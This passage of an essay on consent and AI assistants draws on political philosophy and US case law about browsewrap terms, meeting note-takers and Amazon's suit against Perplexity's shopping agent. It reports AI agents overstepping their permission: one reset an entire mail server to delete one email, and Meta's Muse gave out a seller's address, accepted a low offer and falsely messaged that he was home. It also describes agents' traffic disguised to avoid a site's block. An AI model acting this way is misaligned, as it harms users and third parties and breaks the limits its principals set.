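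Robert Nozick attacked the principle with an example that Simmons discusses at length. Your neighbours find a public address system and set up a rota to entertain the neighbourhood. Each of the 364 other adults takes a day to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and occasionally laugh. After 138 days your turn comes. You would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day to them. Nozick thinks it obvious that you owe your neighbours nothing, and concludes that people can't create obligations for others by giving them benefits.

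Simmons accepts the verdict but not the conclusion, because you received this benefit without accepting it. If a stranger mows your lawn while you are away, you get the same benefit as if you had hired him, but you haven't accepted it. To accept a benefit, you must have tried to get it and succeeded, or have taken it willingly and knowingly. Taking a benefit willingly and knowingly is difficult with what Simmons calls "open" benefits, which people can avoid only by changing how they live, for example by keeping their windows shut all year. A person does so only if she understands where the benefits come from, doesn't regard them as forced on her, and thinks them worth the burdens that come with them.

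Simmons also describes someone who does accept a benefit. A neighbourhood's water is polluted, so a majority votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to contribute, but secretly takes water from it every night. Simmons says Jones owes his share, and would owe it even if he took the water openly while shouting that he would never consent. So accepting a benefit can create an obligation without consent, and anyone who appeals to such an obligation should defend it by pointing to the benefit rather than to consent.

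An unrequested cancellation that saves a man $14 a month is like the lawn mowed in his absence. He receives the saving whether he wants it or not, and keeping it doesn't put him in debt. Someone who gives her assistant jobs all day is more like Jones at the well, since she seeks out the benefit. But Jones owes only a share of the cost, and she presumably pays hers through her subscription. Drinking the water doesn't give Jones's neighbours a right to run his household. The baseball player comes under the umpire's authority, but only for the calls that the game needs. By the same reasoning, a woman who asks an assistant to sort her mail can hardly complain that it reads the mail, but she can complain if it also sends replies.

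### In defence of consent by residence

The philosopher Harry Beran defended Locke's view in 1977. He argued that educated adults know that by staying in a country when they come of age they accept full membership of it, that members of a rule-governed association must keep its rules, and that a state is such an association. He concluded that by staying they take on an obligation to obey. Beran thinks that people who never draw this conclusion may be negligent, and that negligence doesn't prevent consent. Simmons replied that ordinary people don't behave as though they joined anything when they came of age.

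The philosopher Stephen Puryear, in *Consent by Residence* (2019), concedes that Simmons has a point here and tries to repair the theory. He first questions the requirement that consent be intentional. On a visit to Barbados, he saw a sign at the port terminal warning that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to a search. He went in to reach the streets of Bridgetown, without intending to consent to anything, and he thinks he clearly did consent. He also imagines a host who announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to a cleaning charge on their credit card. A guest hears this, gets absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the host may charge her.

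These examples do weaken the requirement of intention, and Simmons later gave some ground. In 1993 he allowed that a man who orders a meal without realising that he must pay for it has still committed himself, if he had no excuse for not knowing. But the port authority and the host can set conditions on coming in or staying because one controls the terminal and the other owns the house. The theory was supposed to establish that a state has similar authority over a whole country, so it cannot assume this. A company may set conditions for using its servers, and using them may well be agreement to those conditions. But the mailbox belongs to the user, and the assistant is a visitor there. A visitor cannot make being allowed to stay count as permission to open the drawers, just as the uncle could not make his nephew's silence count as agreement to sell the horse.

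Puryear next argues that a person can consent without knowing it, provided she could reasonably be expected to know. Travellers understand that they submit to another country's laws by entering it, and Puryear thinks it is easy to see from this that people who stay at home submit to their own country's laws. But a traveller who expects a fine for speeding may know only that the police can fine him, without thinking that he gave them permission. Hume's point was that most people think they must obey whether or not they have given permission.

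Puryear borrows another of Locke's examples to address freedom. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He couldn't leave, but he stays willingly. Puryear thinks most people in liberal democracies are like this man, and guesses that fewer than one in ten residents of the United States would leave if they could. This is a fair answer to the claim that people without an exit can never stay freely, but it doesn't show what they agree to by staying. The man has not agreed to let whoever locked the door read his letters. Similarly, many people are glad to have their AI assistants but would be happy to keep them without the latest update.

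In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) makes a more modest claim for Locke. He reads tacit consent as a rebuttable but reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented. The man on Hume's ship can then rebut it by explaining how he got there. Davis admits that this version of Locke's theory fails all four usual tests for a theory of the duty to obey, and he concludes that the tests are too strict. Such a presumption helps a judge decide afterwards which side has to prove what, but it is less useful to an assistant deciding whether to act, because the user may object only after the assistant has sent the email. The presumption is also reasonable only if most people who behave this way really have consented, which is doubtful when people keep using a product after being sent an email that many of them never opened.

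### How courts treat use as assent

American courts often face this question, usually because a company wants to send a dispute to private arbitration and the customer denies having agreed to that. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes two extremes of online agreement. In a "clickwrap" agreement, the user clicks a box or button to accept the terms, and courts often enforce it. In a "browsewrap" agreement, the terms sit behind a link, and the company treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Locke reasoned in the same way when he treated travelling on a country's highway as consent to its government.

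In the leading case on browsewrap, a customer named Nguyen sued the bookseller Barnes & Noble over a cancelled order for a discounted tablet. The company relied on terms under which he was "deemed to have accepted" arbitration, as the law professor Eric Goldman recounts in the blog post *What's a Browsewrap?* The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found no evidence that Nguyen knew of the terms. According to Justia's summary of *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc* (2014), the court held that a conspicuous link on every page, even one close to the buttons a customer must press, is not enough by itself to bind the customer.

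Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that in 2025 the court twice refused to enforce terms that users had supposedly accepted by signing in. A district judge in California followed one of those rulings in August 2026, in *Skaggs v. X.ai*. Skaggs alleges that Grok, xAI's AI assistant, disclosed his private information. He had opened an account, although he didn't need one to use Grok, and had asked it about his money and health throughout 2025 and 2026. xAI argued that he accepted its terms when he signed up, and again each time he entered a query, most recently in May 2026 (PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*). The judge thought such a regular user should have expected some terms. But xAI had put the notice at the very bottom of the sign-up page, in gray on black, under a line meant for people who already had accounts. On the chat screen,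 the notice was far below the box where users type. Goldman's post *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* reports that the judge held that neither signing up nor asking questions had bound Skaggs to the terms.

The Ninth Circuit was more lenient toward a company in March 2026, when it held in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026) that two women had agreed to Tile's new terms by opening its app. Tile makes small tracking devices, and the women sued because, they said, stalkers had used the devices to follow them. In October 2023, Tile had emailed its account holders that anyone who used its apps from 26 November would be agreeing to the new terms. One of the women, Melissa Broad, found the email in her spam folder in January. The other, who sued as Jane Doe, never knew about it. The court reasoned that the email was clear and that a reasonable company would take later use as assent, whatever the women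 privately understood. It also said that Tile should have given further notice, such as a pop-up in the app, and that a mass email would not always be enough.

Doe had downloaded the app to look for her alleged stalker's tracker. She could hardly have thought that a matter she had never heard of depended on her choice, and a woman who thinks someone is tracking her is in a poor position to compare alternatives. Contract law goes by outward behaviour because each side has to be able to rely on what the other does, but a finding that she assented in law is weak evidence that she gave the kind of consent that makes an act permissible. Goldman also criticises the decision on legal grounds in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, because the judges never asked what the old terms told users about how changes would reach them, or whether an undelivered email would bind someone.

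In August the same court considered whether an employee had agreed to arbitration by keeping his job. Thermo Fisher, a scientific equipment company, had emailed Scott Rickes four times in 2019 about an arbitration agreement, with 45 days to opt out. Its records didn't show that he had opened any of the emails. In *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that continuing to work after the deadline was not assent. The two decisions, neither of which is binding precedent, are hard to reconcile except on the ground that Tile's users did something its email had named. That distinction is thin, because Broad opened the app partly to check that she was not sharing her location, which is about as weak a sign of agreeing to arbitration as continuing to work.

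A man called Pierce accepted the photo site Photobucket's terms in 2008, under which his "continued use" would count as accepting any changes. His last login was in 2014. According to Goldman's *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* (2026), the court held that leaving his photos there for nearly ten years was not continued use. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, which Goldman discusses alongside the Grok case, tenants paid their rent through a website whose terms bound every visitor to whatever version was in force that day. A tenant could find out about a change only by visiting the site, which already counted as accepting it. Over one dissent, a federal appeals court called this "no choice at all" and refused to enforce the arbitration clause, although the tenant had also ticked a box. The majority reasoned that a company that can change its promises whenever it likes has not really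 promised anything.

These disputes are about where and how a customer may sue. Nobody in them claimed that the customer had let the company spend her money or write letters in her name by using its website. If using a service often isn't enough to establish agreement to an arbitration clause, it is hard to see how it could establish agreement to such spending or letters.

### When an assistant gains a new power

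Suppose that when the man with the language course signed up, his assistant could only list his subscriptions and suggest which to drop. In May the company gives it the power to cancel them, and emails him that by continuing to use the assistant he accepts the change. He goes on asking it about trains and recipes, and in June it cancels the course. Under the Tile decision he may well have accepted the new terms. But he would have asked about trains whether he welcomed the new power, hated it or had never heard of it, so his continued use cannot express consent to it.

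Using the new feature itself is better evidence of agreement. If he opens a page headed "Subscriptions I can cancel for you", reads that the assistant will act without asking, and adds his bank account so that it can start, he is close to Hume's foreigner. It also matters what he would lose by refusing. In Plato's *Crito*, which Simmons quotes, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any citizen who dislikes them may leave and take all his property with him. Simmons thinks even this offer might not be enough, because a citizen can't take his home, family and friends with him. A software company can make refusal easier by letting the man turn down the one new power and keep everything else. If he can refuse it only by closing an account that holds years of his correspondence, staying mainly shows that he wants to keep those messages.

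On Locke's account, consent by use lasts only as long as the use, which raises a further difficulty for assistants that work in the background. Someone who connected her mailbox to one of OpenAI's dots in January and lost interest in March may still have an agent acting for her in October. She is not using it, just as Pierce was not using Photobucket, so any permission the agent has must come from what she agreed to in January.

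An employee whose company has put an assistant in her work mailbox has even less choice about using it. If an update lets it answer routine messages in her name, she probably thinks the decision belongs to the IT department, and she could avoid the assistant only by resigning, so both of Hume's main objections apply. Her employer may not need her consent for everything, since it has authority over the company's calendar and can let the assistant move an internal meeting. But it has no such authority over her private affairs, and it cannot waive her rights. If the assistant tells a colleague that she would be happy to work on Saturday, neither her use of the mailbox nor her employer's permission makes that acceptable.

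A phone's operating system is harder still to leave. When an update adds an assistant that reads and sorts messages, the owner keeps using the phone because she needs it to reach her bank and her family. If the manufacturer first asks her plainly whether she wants the assistant, and the phone works as before if she says no, her yes is express consent, so nobody has to infer it from her use. If she can't turn the assistant off, her continued use is no evidence of whether she agrees. A blind man who depends on an assistant to read him his post may also have no good alternative, but he can still consent to it opening his letters, as the wounded man could bind himself to the surgeon, because the company providing the assistant didn't cause his blindness. The phone manufacturer did cause the owner's lack of choice, by deciding to leave out the off switch.

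## People who share a system and people who never chose it

When a blind man lets an AI assistant open his post, he gives permission only for himself. One letter may be from his sister, who writes about her divorce and has never heard of the assistant. He can have her letter read aloud, because anyone who receives a letter may ask for help reading it. But if the company behind the assistant keeps a copy to improve its product, his sister still has grounds to complain, even though his permission means he does not.

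As with the borrowed mower, one person can't consent for another without that person's authorisation. A solicitor can accept an offer for her client, and a director who has to leave a meeting early can give a colleague his proxy. The colleague's vote then counts as the director's only because the director gave him that proxy. So anyone who argues that Ruth's yes also covered Tom has to point to something Tom did to authorise her, and marrying Ruth or working for her isn't enough.

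An assistant can affect three main groups of people besides its user. Some share the account, device or workspace in which it acts, as a couple may share a bank account. Others are present where it operates, such as people on a video call to which a colleague has brought an AI note-taker. The third group owns the computer systems that the assistant enters when it shops or makes bookings for its user.

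### When one sharer agrees and the other refuses

In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the US Supreme Court considered whether police may search a home when one occupant consents and another refuses. During a marital dispute in 2001, Janet Randolph told police officers at the family home that her husband Scott used cocaine. A sergeant asked Scott for permission to search the house, and he refused outright. The sergeant then asked Janet, who agreed and led him to a bedroom, where he found a piece of drinking straw with powder on it. The court held, by five votes to three, that Janet's consent did not make the search reasonable with respect to Scott.

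Justice Souter, writing for the majority, reasoned from ordinary manners. If one occupant invites a visitor in while another stands in the doorway telling him to stay out, most visitors would stay out, because neither occupant has authority over the other. Souter allowed that a household with a recognised hierarchy, such as parent and child, might be different. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that anyone who shares a place takes the risk that the other person will let people in, and that Scott was protected only because he happened to be at the door.

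Roberts was right that a co-occupant's protection depends on luck. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the police had arrested a man in his front yard and were holding him in a squad car when a woman who shared his bedroom let other officers search it. Nobody asked him, and the court allowed the search. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), a man refused a search at the door. The police arrested him and took him away, and about an hour later the woman he lived with agreed to a search. The court allowed that search too.

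None of these rulings means that the absent man consented. The theory in *Matlock* was that people who share a place assume the risk that one of them will open it to others, which limits what the absent man can complain of in court. The majority in *Randolph* also kept its rule narrow for a practical reason, so that the police would not have to look for every occupant who might object.

An assistant seldom has that excuse. Suppose a couple share an online photo library, and the wife's assistant offers to delete 4,000 near-duplicates. If her husband has already said that nobody is to touch the pictures of his late father, her consent doesn't cover those pictures, just as Janet's didn't cover Scott. If he is merely away for the weekend, the assistant can message him and wait for his answer, because the photographs will still be there on Monday. Meanwhile, his wife can let it do whatever each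 of them normally does alone, such as adding pictures or making an album, because he accepted that when they set up the library together.

People who share a device also have claims against each other. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, raises the question of what happens when an agent monitors household devices for security and others with access to the data use it for something else. A man who agreed to a burglar alarm has not agreed to let his wife's assistant use its data to work out when he came home.

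### Six people and a note-taker

On the video call, each speaker has a claim over the recording of her words. The woman whose assistant is taking notes has waived hers, but the other five have not. Their employers may have claims too if the conversation turns to trade secrets. The assistant also sends its notes to everyone invited, including people who didn't attend. Someone who spoke frankly about a delay because the client's finance director was absent may object to the director receiving the notes, even if she didn't mind being recorded.

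Letting someone listen is not the same as letting her record. All six did expect the others to listen, remember and perhaps write things down, and nobody asks permission to use a notebook. But a notebook contains only what one listener thought worth writing, while a recording preserves every word and the sound of the voice, and many of these products also send it to an outside company. People who know this often choose their words differently.

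The organiser decides whom to invite, and she can make recording a condition of attending, as the party host could announce a charge for staying late. If she says so in the invitation and people accept it, they have agreed to be recorded. But she can't accept those terms for anybody else. Her company may be entitled to have its own staff recorded at work, though it can't decide that for the other company's staff.

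Suppose she mentioned nothing beforehand, and a minute into the call a line appears in the chat: "AI notes are on." Everyone stays. Like Locke's traveller on the highway, they are using something that another person controls, and staying may or may not express consent. By Simmons's conditions, it is a weak sign. The message is only a notice, and nobody asked for objections. Anyone who dialled in by telephone can't see the chat. The recording is already running, so nobody had a chance to object before it began. Interrupting a meeting is only awkward, and Simmons doesn't think awkwardness defeats consent, but a candidate in a job interview could miss out on the job by objecting.

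The organiser can fix nearly all of this by explaining who will get the notes and asking, before the recording starts, whether anyone objects. If she then waits for an answer, silence counts for as much as it did in Chairman Jones's boardroom. She needs to ask again when somebody joins late. If one person says no, she should leave the recorder off for all six, since a record of the others' replies would reveal much of what he said. A deaf participant who needs live captions may still have a good claim to them, but that claim depends on what the others can reasonably refuse her, not on whether they agreed.

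American laws differ on whether one participant may record the others. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the federal Wiretap Act generally permits interception if one party to the conversation consents, while California forbids anyone to record a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties. The federal rule is better described as giving the other participants no claim against the person who records them than as letting one person consent for everybody. Without a claim, they have nothing to waive. California gives each participant a claim, and the assistant's owner can waive only her own. The federal permission doesn't apply to someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.

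### The lawsuits over note-takers

In August 2025 a Californian named Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, whose Notetaker joins video meetings as an extra participant and transcribes them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025), Brewer complained that Otter is a third party recording conversations in which it has no part. eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports the allegation that the Notetaker may ask the host for consent, but only if the host has no Otter account, and never asks the other participants. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting software, the Notetaker can join without explicit consent from anyone.

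Brewer's suit is now part of a consolidated class action, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs also attack Otter's privacy policy, which leaves customers to get permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". The policy identifies the people whose consent matters, but the customer may not know that she is responsible for asking them, and the plaintiffs say that few participants ever see the policy. ZwillGen, a law firm, advises companies in this position to get consent themselves or build the product so that nobody can use it without getting consent.

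Otter replied that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. On this view, it is no more an eavesdropper than a tape recorder the host puts on the table. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee declined to dismiss the main claims. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she found it plausible, on the facts alleged, that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

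The judge allowed the claims against Otter.ai under federal and California wiretap law and Illinois's biometric privacy law to proceed, but dismissed the computer-hacking claims with permission to amend them (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). She also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). Her order lets the case continue but does not decide whether Otter did what the plaintiffs allege.

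The judge's reasoning is useful for thinking about consent whoever wins the case. A host who switches on a note-taker is asking for notes, but not obviously for the company to train its models on what her guests say. Even if she did ask for that, she couldn't consent for her guests. Someone with an account may have agreed to more than she remembers. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a California judge dismissed a case about voice data because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up. A guest at someone else's meeting has made no such agreement.

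Another note-taker, Granola, doesn't appear in the meeting because it takes the sound directly from its user's microphone and speakers. Bleicher and Landis report that this is the central complaint in a suit against it, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, since people can't consent to a note-taker they don't know is present. Granola can alert them with chat messages and a video watermark, but the user has to turn these on. The plaintiff also alleges that, on some plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The other people on the call can't opt out because they have no accounts.

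### Amazon's shop and Perplexity's shopper

An assistant that shops on Amazon uses a system that neither its user nor its maker owns. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can find products and buy them for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

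In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued an injunction against Perplexity, which had entered Amazon customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. She thought Amazon was likely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking (Ballard Spahr, 2026). She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook's users had let in a rival company, Power Ventures, after Facebook had told it to keep out. The court held that Power needed authorisation from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored it on its servers. The injunction against Perplexity never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold.

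If consent is personal, the injunction rests on a sound distinction between a customer's permission and Amazon's. A customer can agree to let software read her order history, but she can't agree on Amazon's behalf to let that software connect to Amazon's computers.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August without rejecting that distinction. Comet sends Perplexity screenshots from the user's browser and gets back instructions about where to click, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant as her tool. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon itself, they did not need to decide whether it had authorisation. They added, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). At the hearing, Judge Tung had suggested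 instead that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in (quoted in Stockopedia). On that view, the court would have had to ask whether a customer may authorise Perplexity to use her access.

A ruling that depends on whose computer makes the connection may not last. OpenAI's dots, for example, each work from a cloud computer. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) proposes asking whose task the agent is carrying out. If it is the user's, Wu argues, courts should presume that the agent has her right of access, wherever the software runs. A website could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own ends, such as using her login to collect data for another project. Judge Lee asked a similar question about Otter, and Wu notes that Californian wiretap law has sometimes made the same distinction.

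Wu gives three reasons:

- In the law of agency, an account holder's rights extend to those who act for her, as far as the task requires.
- Someone who may enter a system does not lose that right by choosing a tool its owner dislikes. The Supreme Court has held that a police officer who ran a search he had access to run, but for a forbidden purpose, did not exceed his authorised access.
- Hacking is a crime, and people need fair warning of what is criminal. A user can't see which machine her assistant runs on.

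These are good reasons not to treat her as a hacker or a hacker's accomplice, but they are less relevant to whether Amazon has agreed to anything. If a shop has put up no notice, it is reasonable to presume that customers may bring a bag, or a friend to carry it. Amazon had expressly refused, so its consent cannot be presumed. Wu accepts that Amazon may enforce its terms as a contract and close the accounts of users who break them, and the Ninth Circuit made the same point in a footnote.

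Whether Amazon should be able to refuse is a separate dispute. Wu includes accessibility tools among the software that users bring with them, and a shop that turned away only the blind man's reader would need a better reason than wanting to show him its own advertisements. In remarks added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems either way. He says people would risk liability through ordinary browsing if every website could make its objections legally binding, but he also notes that Amazon had made its wishes very clear and that websites do need to repel attacks. Amazon has an agent of its own, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

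Amazon, supported by a software industry group, asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon has since blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling depended on what Perplexity's servers did and did not do, so new evidence about them could reopen the argument.

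### Where inference from shared use goes wrong

A fourteen-year-old picks up the family tablet and taps "Allow" when the assistant offers to clear out old email. The assistant records that the account holder agreed, but the account and the email belong to his mother, who was out of the room. Software that stores one permission for each account can make this mistake wherever people share a login. To avoid it, an assistant has to track who gave permission and whose belongings it affects, and ask the account holder when it can't tell.

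People also mistake access for permission. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a woman who had moved out of a flat weeks earlier, but still had a key and called the flat "ours", let the police in while the tenant was asleep. The Supreme Court agreed that she had no authority to do so, but held that the search could still be lawful if the officers had reasonably believed that she lived there. Their belief might excuse them, as the mix-up over the form excused Bolinger's doctor, but the tenant had still not given permission. An assistant is in the officers' position when two firms are negotiating a contract in a shared document that it can edit. The software would let it accept all the other firm's changes or delete that firm's comments, but edit access doesn't show that anyone has permitted it to do either.

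Sometimes the affected person has no way to refuse. Bleicher and Landis describe a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent run by another company, SoundHound. She heard that the call would be recorded. She alleges that SoundHound transcribed it, took her name and card details, and kept the information to improve its AI. She could have hung up, but had no reason to because she didn't know SoundHound was involved.

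Perplexity's unlabelled traffic put Amazon in a similar position. Wu does not think that disguising the assistant defeats the presumption of authorisation, since the disguise only helped it go on doing what users had asked. But a site owner who can't recognise an assistant can't block it, so the assistant's access doesn't show that the owner agreed. Likewise, when people on a call can't see an AI note-taker, their silence doesn't show that they accept it. People can object to a visible one, and PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun ejecting AI note-takers before meetings start.

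Some AI note-takers let every participant pause or stop the transcription, while others leave the settings to the host or subscriber, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. When everyone can stop the transcription, it is much more reasonable to infer consent from a participant who doesn't, provided they know about the control and it works. The plaintiffs suing Otter say that its Notetaker kept recording sensitive meetings, including job interviews and medical consultations, even after participants had tried to disable it (MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026)).

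## What an earlier instruction already covers

A volunteer organiser tells her AI assistant to "sort out the rota". Whether she has permitted it to email two volunteers and swap their Saturdays depends on what that instruction covers.

Someone who consents to one thing has not consented to everything that serves the same end. Suppose a woman going on holiday gives a friend her key and asks him to keep her plants alive. He may let himself in, fill a can at the kitchen tap and move a fern out of the sun. An irrigation system would keep the plants alive more reliably than he can, but he may not buy one with the credit card she left in a drawer. By asking for his help, she waived her claim to keep him out of the flat. She did not waive her separate claim to decide how her money is spent, even if spending it would help the plants.

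If permission for an end extended to every means, the vaguest instructions would permit the most. "Ask Priya to take Saturday" would let the assistant send one message, while "sort out the rota" would let it take any step that would put the rota in order. If the man with the unused language course had once told his assistant to help him spend less, it could cancel the course, his newspaper and his daughter's piano lessons. People often give vague instructions because they haven't thought about the details, so vagueness is a poor reason to conclude that they have agreed to all of them.

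But an instruction has to cover some steps it doesn't name, because nobody could delegate anything if they had to list every step. The woman never mentioned the kitchen tap, for example. So the friend needs a way of reading her request that allows some steps she didn't mention, but not everything that would serve her purpose.

### What she meant and what others had to go on

If consent is a state of mind, as Hurd and Alexander think, it would naturally cover whatever the person had in mind. This protects her from permitting things she never meant to permit. But what people have in mind is often vague. Suppose a man tells his assistant to delete the drafts in a folder called "Spring", forgetting that the folder also holds the speech he is writing for his father's funeral. His state of mind doesn't settle whether he permitted the assistant to delete the speech, because he meant both the drafts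 in that folder, which include the speech, and the old clutter he remembered, which doesn't.

Private reservations cause a different problem. A host tells her guest to help himself to anything in the fridge but silently excludes an expensive cheese, which he then eats. If her thoughts set the limits, he took it without permission. Defenders of the mental view can accept this, because they already distinguish wronging someone from being to blame for it. But then the guest can't discover the limits of his permission.

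Dougherty, who thinks that consent requires public behaviour, gives a different answer in *The Scope of Consent* (2021). People appeal to consent to justify themselves to each other, as the guest does when he replies, "You told me I could." On Dougherty's account, the scope of consent depends on the evidence available to both sides about how to interpret it, including the consenting person's words, the setting and their shared customs. The guest had permission to eat the cheese because neither he nor the host could point to anything that suggested an exception. If the host had labelled it "for Saturday", the guest would not have had permission, even if she had said the same words.

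This account also handles the funeral speech better. The file's name indicates what it is, and the man was working on it yesterday. He and the assistant both have access to those facts, which are strong evidence that "the drafts" didn't include the speech.

Dougherty's condition that the evidence be available to both sides matters for assistants because they can have much more evidence than their users. The organiser's assistant may have five years of her email, and may infer from it that she wouldn't mind the assistant writing to volunteers. She can't see that inference, and had no reason to expect anyone to use it to interpret her four words. If Dougherty is right, it can't widen what she permitted. Her old messages could still narrow it. If she once told a colleague that she always rings volunteers herself because emails upset them, the assistant can't rely on the literal meaning of "sort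 out" to justify emailing them.

### The rule for human agents

Estate agents, company buyers and others who act on someone else's behalf also have to judge what an instruction covers. The law calls the person they act for the principal. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wishes him to do it. Section 2.02 extends this to what her instructions imply and to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as he reasonably understands them when he decides how to act.

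If a woman asks a dealer to sell her car, he may photograph it, advertise it and let a buyer test-drive it. He may not trade it for a boat, even a more valuable one, because she asked him to sell it. According to the official commentary, agents should doubt their authority for certain acts, including giving away the principal's property and doing anything with serious legal consequences of its own, such as pledging the property as security for a debt.

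Under the rule, as in Dougherty's account, a wish that the principal has kept to herself has no effect. If the dealer knows what she means by an unusual phrase, he must go by that meaning. If he doesn't know, he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, bearing in mind his duty to put her interests first, and can't choose the reading that earns him a larger commission.

Principals pay for this flexibility, because they must live with whatever an agent does within his authority, including decisions they would not have made themselves. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents don't yet meet the conditions for being trusted in this way. They give three reasons:

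- Agency law assumes one principal and one agent. Several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour by training the model, hosting it and building the product around it, and the user can neither see nor change most of what they do.
- A human agent owes his principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. AI agents can't reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's, report accurately on what they have done, or keep to the limits they have been given.
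- Human agents comply partly because they could lose money, their reputation or their freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, and when several companies built it, it is hard to establish which of them caused a particular failure.

Shapira and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. A clerk who did this would have acted without authority, since no reasonable clerk could think the request covered it. The rule for human agents therefore gives the right result in this case. But a principal who relies on the rule also needs to be fairly confident beforehand that her agent will notice when a step is out of proportion to the task, which she can usually assume of a clerk.

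An instruction to an AI agent can permit more than it states. Someone who tells an assistant to book the 9:15 to Leeds has surely permitted it to look up the fare. Cheong and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns legal status and liability, while the scope of a permission depends on what the person who gave it conveyed. Their argument does give developers a reason to build in less latitude than section 2.02 allows a human agent. They point out that the judgement expected of a human agent becomes a design specification when the agent is a machine, so somebody has to anticipate the difficult cases and write them down.

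### A keyboard for sale in Toronto

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he asked Meta's Muse to manage his Marketplace listings for one day, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Within a day, a buyer Robb had never heard of was outside his home late at night. Muse had agreed to a deal and given the buyer Robb's address, and when the buyer arrived it sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account (Sataua 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). Robb was out and didn't know about any of this.

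In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026) reports that the seller, Robb, had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, but that Muse never asked whether it could share the address or arrange a visit. Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to reveal sensitive information or to commit its user to a meeting.

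Robb's permission arguably covered the address, since a buyer has to know where the keyboard is to collect it. Meta (2026) had also announced in March that Marketplace's automatic replies, which predate Muse, could use the pickup location in a listing. A seller who enters a pickup location and turns on automatic replies has given some evidence that he wants buyers to learn it.

A buyer needs the pickup address only once the seller has agreed to a pickup. A friend answering messages for Robb would have understood that the address was for a buyer Robb was expecting, at a time when he would be there. Selling the keyboard did not require revealing the address before Robb had agreed to a visit, and he could not take the address back afterwards the way he could correct a wrong price.

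The other steps are easier to judge. Answering questions about the keyboard was plainly within the scope of automatic replies. Haggling may have been part of managing a listing, but TechRadar reports that Muse accepted a low offer. A friend who didn't know Robb's lowest price would have phoned him before agreeing to one. Setting a time for the visit was not covered, because permission to answer someone's messages doesn't include permission to make appointments for him. An instruction to sell a keyboard also doesn't cover telling a buyer that the seller is at home when he isn't.

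The buyer reasonably thought he was dealing with Robb. Agency law protects such outsiders through the rule of apparent authority. If a principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that an agent may act for him, a bargain the agent makes can bind the principal even if he never authorised it. But this rule decides who should bear the loss from the misunderstanding. Even if a court had held Robb to the price, Muse would have agreed to it without his permission. The sale fell through, Robb and the buyer made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

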